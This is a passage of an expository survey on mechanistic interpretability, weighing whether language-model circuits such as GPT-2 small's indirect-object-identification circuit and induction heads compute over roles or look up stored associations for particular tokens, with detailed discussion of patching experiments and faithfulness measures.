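# Role-general algorithms and lookups over seen fillers in explanations of language-model circuits

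## Roles, fillers and what a circuit explanation claims

A circuit explanation describes how a language model performs a particular task by identifying which of the model's parts are involved, how they pass results to one another, and what rule they carry out together. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the internal computations of neural networks, have published such explanations for copying a repeated sequence, adding numbers and working out which of two people receives a gift. An explanation can identify the parts correctly without establishing which words the rule applies to. The rule may apply to any word in the right position in the sentence, or only to certain words about which the model has stored something in particular. The evidence may also cover only certain words because the researchers tested no others.

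Much of the work on this question goes back to the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) called this task indirect object identification (IOI) and tried to explain how GPT-2 small performs it. GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 124 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards. The rule they proposed is to find all the names so far, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the name that remains.

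### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 small, like the models behind today's chatbots, is a transformer. It takes in text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and scores every token in that vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. These scores are called logits, and a standard formula turns them into probabilities. For IOI, the useful quantity is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over more than 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues found an average gap of 3.56 in favor of the right name. On a single prompt, a gap of that size means the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

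Between text and scores, the first step is a lookup. Each token has its own vector, a list of numbers fixed in training and known as its embedding, and the model fetches that vector from a table and adds another that encodes the token's position. From there on, each position in the text has a running vector, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and every layer reads from it and adds a result back in. If h is the stream as it enters a layer, the layer computes

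h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′),

so the final vector is the embedding plus the sum of everything that any component wrote along the way. A last table, the unembedding, converts that sum into logits. Because the contributions simply add up, it makes sense to ask what one component contributed.

The attention term is a sum over attention heads, of which GPT-2 small has 12 in each of its 12 layers. Heads are the only components that carry information from one position to another. At each position, a head forms a "query" vector, compares it with the "key" vectors at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the comparisons into weights. It then uses these weights to average the "value" vectors at the same positions, and writes a transformed version of the average into the stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads is separable from what it copies, because different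 matrices determine each. A head could therefore read from wherever the unrepeated name stands and copy whatever it finds there. The architecture does not guarantee this, because the matrices act on vectors that come from particular tokens and may work well for some tokens and badly for others.

The other term is the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which works on one position at a time. Its formula is MLP(x) = W_down · f(W_up · x), where f is a simple nonlinear function, though the notation for the matrices varies. Each hidden unit, or neuron, responds when the incoming vector matches a stored pattern, and then adds a stored vector to the stream. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a paper on a tool for locating and editing facts in transformers, credits Geva and colleagues (2021) with interpreting the patterns as keys and the vectors as values. Under this interpretation, the MLP is a table of associations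 between incoming patterns and output vectors.

Knowing whether a mechanism is built from attention or MLPs is not enough to tell whether it follows a rule or looks up entries in a list. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a large survey of the field, describes attention as routing information between tokens and MLPs as often transforming features and retrieving facts. But this division is loose. Elhage and colleagues showed that a transformer with a single layer of attention and no MLPs can be written out as tables. One table records which token tends to follow which ("Barack", then "Obama"), and others record how an earlier token A and a present token B change the chances of a next token C.

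### Circuits, patching and faithfulness

A transformer can be drawn as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs, with an edge wherever one component's output feeds into another. A circuit is a part of that graph that researchers believe performs a task. The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues consists of 26 attention heads, with different heads performing each of the rule's three steps.

The main tool for finding such a circuit is activation patching. An activation is the vector a component outputs on a given prompt. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as three runs of the model. The clean run uses the original prompt. The corrupt run uses a prompt without the crucial information, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to", where no name repeats and no answer stands out. In the third run, the researcher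 inserts one component's activation from one prompt into the run on the other and lets the rest of the model compute as usual. If putting a corrupt activation into the clean run shrinks the gap between "Mary" and "John", the model's answer depended on that component. Putting a clean activation into the corrupt run tests whether the component can restore the right answer.

Resample ablation applies the same swap to everything outside a proposed circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues define it for a single edge from component u to component v. While the model runs on the clean prompt, v receives the value that u computed on the corrupt prompt. When all the edges outside the circuit are ablated this way, the remaining performance comes from the circuit alone.

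Wang and colleagues used a variant, mean ablation, which replaces a component's activation with its average over a reference set of prompts. Their reference prompts kept the sentence frames of the IOI prompts but used three unrelated names. They note that averaging removes only the information that varies across the set, so constant information, such as the fact that a head is outputting a name, is preserved. The ablated heads therefore still supply the information that a name belongs here, and the circuit only has to supply which one, so this test cannot show whether the mechanism depends on its fillers being names. Wang and colleagues also left the MLPs in place throughout. They report that the model still performed well when they removed any single MLP except the first, but could not do the task when they removed all the later ones together.

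Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model. With the other heads ablated, the 26 heads of the IOI circuit kept 87% of the original logit difference. Later work mostly uses a normalized score, which Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, write as

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)),

where m is the logit difference, C the circuit, G the full model and ∅ the model with the whole circuit ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the model, and 0 that it does no better than nothing.

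A high score is evidence about a circuit's performance on a particular dataset, and it can reveal little about mechanism. According to Barez and colleagues, this line of work defines a capability as a set of prompts that exercise it, and a circuit succeeds if it recovers the model's performance on that set. Rai and colleagues, for example, searched Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a single circuit on a half-and-half mixture of addition problems and puzzles about which object is in which box. The circuit they found scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box puzzles. But a circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on the box puzzles, and one found on the box puzzles alone scored 0.12 on addition. The faithful circuit for the mixture therefore combined two largely different mechanisms.

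The faithfulness score also doesn't reliably identify which circuit will do better on new prompts. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size from the same discovery method and finds pairs in which the more faithful circuit does worse on held-out data. In one setting, choosing the more faithful circuit in such pairs lowered performance by 11.75 percentage points on average.

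### Roles and fillers

A role is a place in a structure, and a filler is the word that occupies it. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, use the sentence "the actor will see the chef", where "actor" fills the role of subject, "see" that of verb and "chef" that of object. "The chef will see the actor" uses the same words but swaps the roles of "actor" and "chef", so a model that stored the words without their order could not distinguish the two sentences.

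Zhang and McCoy use Paul Smolensky's tensor product representations, a proposal from cognitive science for how vectors could encode this. Every filler has a vector f and every role a vector r. The sentence is encoded as the sum of the products f ⊗ r, one for each pair. Multiplying that sum by a vector matched to one role cancels the other terms and returns the filler of that role. The operation depends only on the role and works the same way for "chef" and "linguist", so a network could use it to compute over roles. Zhang and McCoy found that sums of this form accounted for more than 60% of the variance in the sentence vectors of three language models, and for more than 90% in three models built to produce such vectors. Their sentences drew on 77 occupations and five verbs, so the result describes how those models encode familiar words. It does not by itself establish that later computation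 treats all fillers alike.

In the IOI sentence, the two roles of interest are the giver, filled by "John", and the receiver, filled by "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates (fixed sentences with slots). They filled the slots from a list of 100 English first names and a hand-made list of 20 common words for places and objects.

A role must be defined without reference to its occupant, but more than one definition can meet that requirement. In every one of those prompts, "the person who receives the gift" and "the name that occurs only once" pick out the same word. To separate the two roles, Wang and colleagues added a sentence about the receiver, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and the gift, so that both names repeat. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the ordinary prompts. The model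 evidently relies more on repetition than on who receives what. This finding is about which role the computation tracks, and a mechanism can track the wrong role and still treat every name the same way.

### Renaming as a definition

A mechanism treats all fillers alike if renaming them changes its answer by the same renaming and in no other way. Write x for a prompt, f(x) for the answer, and π for a renaming, a one-to-one mapping of a set of fillers onto itself. The mechanism is role-general over that set if, for every π,

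f(π(x)) = π(f(x)).

Suppose π swaps "Mary" with "Alice" and "John" with "Tom" at every occurrence. The original answer is "Mary", so the right-hand side is "Alice". The left-hand side is the model's output after "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to". The equation holds for this prompt and this π if that output is "Alice". π must be one-to-one, because sending both names to "Alice" would erase the difference the task depends on.

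The definition comes from formal languages, where the name of a bound variable has no meaning, so a function that adds one to x is the same as a function that adds one to y. Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, split the vocabulary into interchangeable tokens, which a renaming may permute, and fixed tokens, which it leaves unchanged. They built a transformer that provably satisfies the equation. It processes one parallel copy of the input for each interchangeable token, using the same weights for every copy, so renaming only reorders the copies. *Lexinvariant Language Models* (2023) goes further and gives each symbol a new random vector in every sequence, so the model can't carry knowledge of a particular symbol from one sequence to another.

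An ordinary transformer has no such guarantee, because each token has its own learned embedding. Işık and Li cite studies in which language models' performance on programming tasks fell by up to 70% after edits that preserve a program's meaning, such as renaming variables.

They also use a graded measure, alpha-covariance. Take n renamed versions of one prompt, collect the answers, undo the renaming in each, and count the different answers that remain, u. The score is 1 − (u − 1)/(n − 1), so 11 versions that leave three different answers score 0.8. The measure is coarse for a task like IOI. A model that always outputs the repeated name scores 1, even though it is always wrong. If only two different answers occur, the score is 0.9 whether one of the 11 versions deviates or five do.

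Applying the equation to a pretrained model requires deciding what f(x) stands for and which fillers π may permute. If f(x) stood for the exact probabilities, no pretrained model would satisfy the equation, since some names are more likely than others in any context. For IOI it is more sensible to let f(x) be the model's choice between the two names in the prompt. The set of fillers matters because a mechanism might satisfy the equation over English first names but not over a set that also includes cities or punctuation marks.

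### Twenty-nine names

Suppose an analyst tests a model on IOI prompts with one sentence frame and a list of 29 names. There are 29 choices for the first name and 28 for the second, and either name can repeat as the giver, which makes 29 × 28 × 2 = 1,624 prompts. A lookup table that pairs each prompt with its answer would score 100%, and so would the rule "output the name that occurs only once". The two mechanisms give the same answer to every prompt, so no statistic computed from these answers can distinguish them.

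Adding a thirtieth name raises the number of possible prompts to 30 × 29 × 2 = 1,740, of which 116 contain the new name. The rule gives the correct answer for all 116, but the table has no entries for them.

Size alone does not rule out a table of whole prompts in a model with 124 million parameters, but a smaller lookup, used as part of the rule, is more plausible. It would have 29 entries, one for each name, and would mark the token as a name or boost it in the output. This mechanism would also answer all 1,624 prompts. Detecting it requires testing with a new name, because if prompts were held out at random, each name would still occur in the others.

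The same arithmetic applies to a real case in Adhikari (2025), *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*. Adhikari trained very small transformers on a symbolic version of IOI with six names, which allow 6 × 5 × 2 = 60 prompts, and every training batch contained all 60. A model with one layer and two heads reached perfect accuracy. Because training covered every name, that accuracy is equally compatible with a rule and with a lookup table. Evidence that the model computes the answer has to come from its internals. Adhikari found that one head writes roughly the sum of the two names into the residual stream and the other writes roughly their difference, so the wrong name cancels out.

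### Two senses of "seen"

In Adhikari's experiment, the training data and the analyst's prompts were the same 60 sequences. For a pretrained model they differ, so a "seen" filler may be one that appeared in the pretraining data or one that appears in the dataset the analyst used to find the circuit. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on text from the web, not on the IOI templates, so a name missing from the list of 100 may still have appeared thousands of times in the training data.

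Most "new" fillers in the literature are new only to the analyst. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026), for example, tests six models on IOI with 27 held-out sentence frames and 40 new names, alongside the 15 templates of Wang and colleagues. All the names are single tokens. The usual methods for building a vocabulary reserve single tokens for strings that are common in text, so each name almost certainly appeared often in the model's training data. Success on such names is good evidence that an explanation holds beyond the analyst's list, but much weaker evidence of how the model would handle a word that was absent from its training data.

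Failure on new fillers is ambiguous too. The model may rely on associations with particular words and have none for the new ones. Or the model may handle the new words well, but the analyst may have fitted the circuit too closely to the original list. Such overfitting can happen because the standard procedure, as Rai and colleagues describe it, scores each edge by its average effect over the dataset and keeps the edges with the highest scores. An edge that the model needs only for names outside the list has no effect on the model's output for names on the list, so the procedure discards it.

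Running the full model on the new fillers helps distinguish these possibilities. If the full model fails, the choice of circuit is not the cause. If it succeeds where the circuit fails, the circuit is too narrow, though the missing parts may do either the same computation or a different one. Narrow circuits seem to be common. Rai and colleagues built variants of four tasks, including IOI, by changing the complexity, the syntax or the kind of filler (for instance, single letters instead of names), and tested whether the circuit for one variant stayed faithful on another. Circuits stayed faithful in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs of variants, and for only 3 of the 21 IOI pairs. Most of these changes altered more than the fillers, so the results show how closely circuits fit their datasets in general and do not isolate the effect of new words. A difference in wiring also doesn't prove a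 difference in rule, since Bayat Makou and colleagues found circuits with different edges that carried out the same computation.

One network can also contain both kinds of mechanism. To check their methods, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two cues. Under one cue, the model had to copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the query. Under the other, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized list of token pairs. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components.

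There are three views of how the circuits found in pretrained models work. The first is that they run role-general algorithms, so the answer depends on where a filler appears and not on which filler it is. The opposite view is that they look up what the model has stored about particular fillers and have nothing to retrieve for others. The intermediate view is that their mechanisms are category-general, meaning that they work for any member of a word class, such as first names, but not for words outside it. The three-step rule for IOI is the usual example of a role-general algorithm, although its first step, "find all the names", presupposes a category.

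## The case that circuits compute over roles

According to the role-general view, a circuit first finds a position in the prompt and then copies the word there, which could be any word the copying step can handle. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small is the best-documented example, because Wang and colleagues traced it head by head and tested several of the heads on random tokens as well as names.

### How the IOI circuit reaches its answer

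Wang and colleagues used path patching, a narrower form of activation patching, to learn which heads feed which. Path patching replaces one head's output only along the direct route to a chosen later component and holds the other heads at their original values. They began with the heads that affect the logits directly, then looked for the heads that affect those, and continued back toward the input.

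It starts at the second "John", where three duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and apparently copy its position. Four induction heads get nearly the same information in another way. Two previous token heads have already recorded, at the position of "went", that the word before it was "John". The induction heads at the second "John" match that record and therefore attend to "went". Both sets of heads add information about the first "John"'s position to the residual stream at the second.

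The model produces its answer after the final "to", so this information has to move there. Four S-inhibition heads (S for the subject of the sentence) move it. They are active at "to", attend mainly to the second "John", and write into the queries of the heads that select the answer, making those heads attend less to "John". When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all four along this route with outputs from prompts about three unrelated people, attention shifted from "Mary" back toward the first "John".

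Three name mover heads late in the network produce the answer. They attend to the names in the sentence, with an average of 0.59 of their attention on the right name, and copy what they attend to. Two negative name movers instead lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedges the model's predictions and so limits its loss when it is wrong.

The circuit also has backup heads. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They counted eight of these as backup name movers, four of which behave much like the originals. This redundancy could hide a failure on particular words, since one head may copy a name that another handles badly. It also makes the account of the circuit harder to complete. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would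 affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found some that left the two 3.09 apart in logit difference, a large gap given that the original logit difference was 3.56.

### Position signals and token signals

The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from "John" in two ways. They could send what Wang and colleagues call a token signal, which identifies the repeated word so that the name movers avoid it wherever it occurs. Or they could send a position signal, which identifies where the repeated word first occurred so that the name movers avoid that position whatever word is in it.

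To measure each separately, Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on altered prompts, took the outputs of the S-inhibition heads, and inserted them into the run on the original prompt. Suppose the altered prompt is "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to". The repeated name stands in the same places as before, so the position signal is still correct, but the token signal now concerns Tom, who does not appear in the original sentence. If the altered prompt begins "When John and Mary" and John is still the giver, the token signal is correct and the position signal points to the wrong name. Combining such changes gave six conditions, with these average logit differences between the right and the wrong name:

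| Token signal | Position signal correct | Position signal inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated name ("John") | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Other name ("Mary") | 1.77 | −3.16 |

When the signals conflict, position wins. With a correct position signal and a token signal against "Mary", the model still prefers "Mary". With the reverse combination it prefers "John". Wang and colleagues summarize the results as

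logit difference ≈ 2.31 p + 0.99 t,

where p is 1 for a correct position signal and −1 for an inverted one, and t is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows of the table. The average error is 7% of the baseline difference.

The position signal is role-like because it picks out a word by its place in a structure. In the condition with unrelated names, the inserted activations contain nothing useful about John or Mary, yet 69% of the original logit difference remains. This amounts to a renaming test inside the network, in which an activation computed for one pair of names remains largely effective for another. The position also seems to be relative. When Wang and colleagues took the activations from prompts with longer openings but the same distance between the two occurrences of the repeated name, the logit difference hardly changed (3.57, against 3.56 before).

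The duplicate token and induction heads, which supply the signal, are even less sensitive to the choice of name. When Wang and colleagues patched these heads' outputs the same way, changing the position information produced at least 88% of the drop they had seen when patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing the names but keeping their positions produced less than 8% of it.

The token signal alone is consistent with the role-general view, because a rule such as "avoid whichever word occurs twice" has to represent that word somehow and can still treat all words alike. But this signal depends on the vector for a particular name, so any uneven treatment of names would be more likely to come from this signal than from the position signal. The experiments replaced names only with other ordinary names, so the results cannot show whether the signals would persist with other kinds of words.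 The experiments also do not test the objects and places in the sentence, although the model seems to fail more often with some objects than with others.

### How reliably the name movers copy

Finding the right position is of little use if the last step can copy only some of the words that appear there. Wang and colleagues tested that step. They took the residual stream at a name's position, just after the first MLP, and multiplied it by the matrices that determine what a name mover copies, which simulates a head attending only to that name. They then converted the result into scores for every token in the vocabulary and checked whether the name was among the top five. Over 1,000 samples, each of the three name movers passed more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

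That is strong evidence of copying, since the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, but weaker evidence that copying works for every name. The names came from a list of 100, so a head that always failed on four of them could still score about 96%. The test also starts after the first MLP, so any special processing of names in that MLP has already happened.

The study's best evidence about words other than names comes from sequences of 100 tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary and then repeated. Two of the three duplicate token heads were among the three heads that attended most strongly to the earlier copy of the current token. The two previous token heads attended more strongly than any other heads to the token just before. Two of the induction heads were among the five that attended most strongly to the token after the earlier copy. Most of the name movers, including the backups,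 also raised the logit of the actual next token. GPT-2 small therefore uses many of the same heads for names and for arbitrary tokens.

The third duplicate token head is an exception, as it did not stand out on random tokens. Wang and colleagues found that on ordinary web text it usually attends to the current token, but attends to the earlier occurrence when the current token is a repeated name. Such a head is category-general at best. The circuit may combine parts that work on any token with a few that respond specifically to names, and tests of single heads cannot show how well the whole circuit would work if something else replaced the names.

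### Induction heads

The induction heads in the IOI circuit also act on other kinds of text. If token A was followed by B earlier in the text and A occurs again, an induction head makes B more likely. For instance, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the logit of "sat". Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads in small attention-only transformers, and Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied them across 34 models in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022).

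The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. The earlier head writes into each position information about the token before it, so the position of "sat" now carries a record of "cat". When "cat" occurs again, the induction head's query matches that record, so the head attends to "sat" and copies it. Because the head selects a position by its preceding token and copies the token at that position, the procedure doesn't require a stored association between "cat" and "sat".

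Olsson and colleagues built this generality into their definition. A head counts as an induction head if, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, it attends to the token (B) that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (A) and raises B's logit. They contrast this with memorizing a fixed table of which tokens tend to follow which, and write that the rule applies "regardless of what A and B are."

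The claim is well supported if it is about pairs of tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion ordered pairs, about 20 times the number of parameters in GPT-2 small, and most of the pairs in a random sequence will never have occurred in training. A model that continues such sequences can't be relying on a table of pairs. It could still depend on something learned separately for each token, because the head has to match two occurrences of A and turn the vector for B into a high score for B. The model may have learned to do this well for some tokens and badly for others. The definition averages scores over random tokens, which would hide this difference, and there is evidence that copying gets worse as tokens get rarer.

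Olsson and colleagues write that induction heads can work on unfamiliar text as long as the patterns early in the text are representative of those that come later. They also propose that similar heads in large models complete patterns approximately, matching a token to an earlier one that merely resembles it. They argue that such heads may account for most of what language models learn from their prompts. The evidence for this claim is causal in small models but mostly correlational in large ones. Approximate matching would depend on which words the model represents as similar, so unlike exact matching, it would not treat all fillers alike.

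### Abstract rules in larger models

Some tasks can be solved by using the roles of tokens but not by literal copying. For example, a prompt might contain "iac, ilege, iac", then "ptest, yi, ptest", then "ks, ixe" with the last token missing. The answer is "ks", because each group ends with the token that began it. Neither "ks" nor "ixe" appears in the earlier groups, so there is no earlier continuation to copy.

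Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used puzzles like this to look for a circuit that represents the rule apart from the tokens. Every puzzle followed either the ABA rule, as in the example, or the ABB rule, where the third item repeats the second. They drew the tokens at random from the model's vocabulary and used no token in more than one group of the same puzzle. Most of the experiments used Llama-3.1 70B, a 2024 model from Meta. It answered 95% of the puzzles correctly after two complete examples.

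Yang and colleagues propose that the model solves them in three stages:

- In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the tokens within a group. At the third item of "iac, ilege, iac", such a head attends to the first item because the tokens match. What it copies from there is mainly the item's place in the group, and much less the token itself. The result is a label, A or B, for the role that the third item plays.
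- In middle layers, symbolic induction heads work at the end of the prompt. They attend to the third items of the complete groups, read off their labels, and predict the label of the missing item.
- In late layers, retrieval heads use the predicted label to find the matching item in the last group and copy its token.

In this task the label is effectively a slot number, so it resembles the position signal in GPT-2 small. In both cases the model selects a position before it retrieves a word.

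The main experiment tests whether a head carries the rule or the literal answer by patching between two prompts with the same answer. The ABA prompt is the one above. The ABB prompt rearranges the same tokens as "ilege, iac, iac", then "yi, ptest, ptest", then "ixe, ks". Its answer is also "ks", but because the rule is now to repeat the second item. Yang and colleagues inserted a head's output from the ABB prompt into the run on the ABA prompt. If the head carries only the literal answer, this should change nothing, because the answers are identical. A head that carries the rule should make the model apply ABB to "ks, ixe" and answer "ixe", which is wrong for both prompts.

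A companion experiment kept the rule and changed the answer. Both prompts followed ABA, but one ended in "ks, ixe" and the other in "ixe, ks". Patching between them should have an effect if a head carries the token, and none if it carries only the rule. In both experiments the score was the change in how far the model preferred the expected new answer y* to the original answer y:

s = [f\*(y\*) − f\*(y)] − [f(y\*) − f(y)],

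where f gives the logits in the ordinary run and f\* those in the patched run.

The two experiments identified different parts of the network. Rule patching had effects in early layers at the third item of each example, and then in middle layers at the end of the prompt. Token patching had an effect in later layers, also at the end of the prompt. Yang and colleagues kept only heads whose scores passed a permutation test, with a threshold that held the chance of any false positive across all heads below 5%. These heads' attention patterns matched the proposed stages.

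Ablation showed that the model depends on the high-scoring heads of each of the three types. When Yang and colleagues removed heads of any one type, starting with the highest-scoring, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. In two controls, they removed either the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers or random heads, and had to remove almost all of the model's heads to get the same effect.

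The two prompts in the rule experiment contain the same tokens, so the experiment shows that a head's output depends on the tokens' roles, but not that the output has the same form for other tokens. Yang and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to tell ABA from ABB using the outputs of the identified heads, then tested it on puzzles made from entirely different tokens. It was right 98.6% of the time for symbol abstraction heads and 98.1% for symbolic induction heads, whereas a classifier that had learned to recognize particular tokens would have failed.

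Decoding shows that information is present in a common form, but not that the model uses it in that form. Experiments on function vectors give some evidence that it does. A function vector is the average output of certain heads over many prompts for the same task. To find such heads, Yang and colleagues scrambled the answers in a prompt's examples, replaced one head's output at the end of the prompt with its average over intact prompts, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability this restored. An average over prompts with different random tokens can contain little about any one token. The heads that scored well on this test were largely the symbolic induction heads, and the correlation between scores on this test and symbolic induction scores was 0.86, although a single head restored less than about 0.01 of probability.

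Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reported much larger effects. The paper traced the three stages in three model families and found that the circuit was already working before the models reached high accuracy. Inserting activations from prompts with more examples raised accuracy from 17% to 88% on prompts with one example, and from 1% to 56% on prompts with none. Inserting scaled-up function vectors into prompts without examples raised accuracy to as much as 86%, so the vectors could largely replace the symbolic induction stage.

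The labels still depend partly on their fillers. Yang and colleagues tested whether heads' outputs across many prompts were more alike when the roles matched or when the tokens matched. For symbol abstraction heads, the similarities correlated at 0.56 with the pattern expected from roles and at 0.24 with the pattern expected from tokens. Symbolic induction heads came closer to representing only roles, with correlations of 0.69 and 0.03. Yang and colleagues leave open whether models carry out symbolic rules exactly or only approximate them. Their analysis of attention patterns used only puzzles that the model had answered correctly, so it could not show whether the 5% of failures involve particular tokens.

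These results do not show that GPT-2 small works the same way. Yang and colleagues repeated the patching on 12 other models. Those from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families solved the puzzles almost perfectly with ten examples, and all had significant heads of each type. The four sizes of GPT-2 did poorly and showed no robust evidence of symbol abstraction heads. Symbolic induction heads are largely distinct from ordinary induction heads. In Llama-3.1 70B, scores for the two types had a correlation of only 0.11.

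Yang and colleagues found the same three stages in two harder tasks, where the model relied more on stored knowledge. In the letter puzzles, the model had to complete patterns such as "i j k" becoming "i j l", where the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. MLPs had their main effect after the retrieval heads, which suggests that the model first fetches a letter by its role and then looks up its neighbor. In word analogies such as "rich : poor", the model also has to supply a word that is not in the prompt. Heads that mattered for synonyms tended not to matter for antonyms, and for symbolic induction heads the correlation between the two sets of scores was −0.63. So fetching a filler by its role can be one step in a computation whose next step depends on what the filler is.

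### A role–filler circuit in a small trained model

The separation of role and filler is easier to see in a model small enough to take apart completely. In *Circuit explained*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) trained a transformer with two encoder and two decoder layers on an artificial language. Each prompt defines some symbols as colors, such as "A = red", "B = blue" and "D = pink", and defines functions by example. If "B S D" gives "pink blue pink", then S means "third item, first item, third item". The model must apply S to a new pair, so "A S B" should give "blue red blue".

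Tang and colleagues found that the model does this with positions. Some heads convert the example's output into a list of slots, others attach the new colors to those slots, and an output head reads the colors off in order. To test this account, they swapped the position information for the two arguments early in the circuit. As the account predicts, the output head's attention moved to the other color, and the model's accuracy fell from 94% to 76%. Randomly shuffling the position information did not have this systematic effect. The swap did not completely reverse the answers because other heads perform some of the same functions.

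The test prompts contained new combinations of definitions, but the same six colors and nine symbols as in training. Because a symbol's meaning changes from prompt to prompt, a fixed table of meanings would be useless, and the circuit has to treat the familiar symbols as interchangeable. This is little evidence of how the circuit would handle a tenth symbol, because training would never have adjusted that symbol's vector. The roles are also rigid, since performance fell to chance when Tang and colleagues moved the function symbol from the middle of the expression to the front.

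### When both names repeat

A serious objection to the published account of IOI is to how it defines the role. If a sentence about the receiver, such as "Mary was happy", comes before the gift, both names repeat. The three-step rule then discards both and leaves no name to predict, but GPT-2 small still tends to continue with "Mary".

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, investigated how. They used 200 prompts of this type, and 200 in which the receiver's name occurs three times. On the prompts with two repeated names, the full model's average logit difference was 2.12, which corresponds to odds of about eight to one in favor of the right name. They then ran the original IOI circuit on the same prompts. It did better than the model it was supposed to explain:

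| Prompts | Full model | Original IOI circuit | Circuit found for these prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the giver's name repeats | 3.48 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| Both names repeat | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Receiver's name occurs three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

Nainani and colleagues traced much of the original circuit's apparently strong generalization to the way researchers evaluate a circuit. They named the effect "S2 hacking", after the label for the second occurrence of the subject. Wang and colleagues had specified the positions at which each head receives its input, and in their circuit the duplicate token heads receive input from the second "John" but from no other repeated name. To run the circuit alone, the researcher replaces everything else with average activations, including the paths from the second "Mary". Because of this choice of paths, the circuit receives information that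 "John" repeats but not that "Mary" does, so it suppresses "John" every time.

On ordinary IOI prompts this causes no problem, since only one name repeats. On the new prompts, it means the original circuit's high scores are not evidence that the model's mechanism generalizes. In the full model, several heads divide their attention about equally between the two repeated names. One S-inhibition head also does this in the full model, but in the isolated circuit it attends much more to "John".

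Nainani and colleagues therefore searched for new circuits. For prompts in which both names repeat, they restored ten edges leading from the second "Mary". For prompts with three occurrences of the receiver's name, they restored ten more. The original circuit has 110 edges, which make up 92% of the 120 edges in the first new circuit and 85% of the 130 in the second. All three circuits consist of the same 26 heads. Path patching over the whole model revealed no additional name movers, and the same S-inhibition heads still had the largest effects on the name movers' queries.

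This reuse is better evidence for a general mechanism than the original circuit's scores. But the search began with the original circuit and added to it, so the overlap figures are less independent than they appear. The new circuits also recover only 77% and 78% of the full model's logit difference. Without the added edges, the circuit overshoots the model by 29% on one type of prompt and by 159% on the other. This fits with Rai and colleagues' finding that circuits for variants of IOI seldom stay faithful on one another's prompts, even when, as here, the heads are the same.

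How the model chooses between two repeated names is only partly understood. Three of the four S-inhibition heads attend more to the second "John" than to the second "Mary", even in the full model. Wang and colleagues had already reported that they could not explain these heads' attention patterns. Nainani and colleagues found that the order of the names plays a part, since the model does better when the receiver's name comes first, and one of the previous token heads attends mostly to whichever name appeared first.

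The objection shows that the three-step rule does not fully describe what GPT-2 small does, but it does not show that the model looks up particular names. "The name that came first" and "the repeated name in the last clause" describe roles, just as "the name that occurs only once" does. Nainani and colleagues changed the structure of the sentence but still filled it with names from a list, so their results do not show how the same 26 heads would handle other fillers.

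## The case that circuits look up stored associations

According to the lookup view, a circuit can give the right answer for every name on a list because its weights contain a separate entry for each one. The case for this view rests partly on what a transformer's weights can store and partly on what gradient descent tends to store there. Gradient descent is the standard training procedure, which repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error on the training data.

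### Tables in MLPs and attention heads

The simplest lookup table uses one MLP neuron per entry. Suppose every token's embedding has length 1 and any two embeddings are at right angles, so their dot product is 0. If a neuron's input weights are the embedding of "Mary" and it activates only when the dot product exceeds 0.5, it responds to "Mary" and to no other token. Its output weights can add any vector to the residual stream, such as one that marks the token as a first name or raises the logit of a particular answer. A lookup over 29 names would need only 29 such neurons.

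A single matrix can hold many entries at once. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, describe weight matrices as associative memories, which store pairs of vectors as a weighted sum of products:

W = Σ α_ij v_j u_iᵀ.

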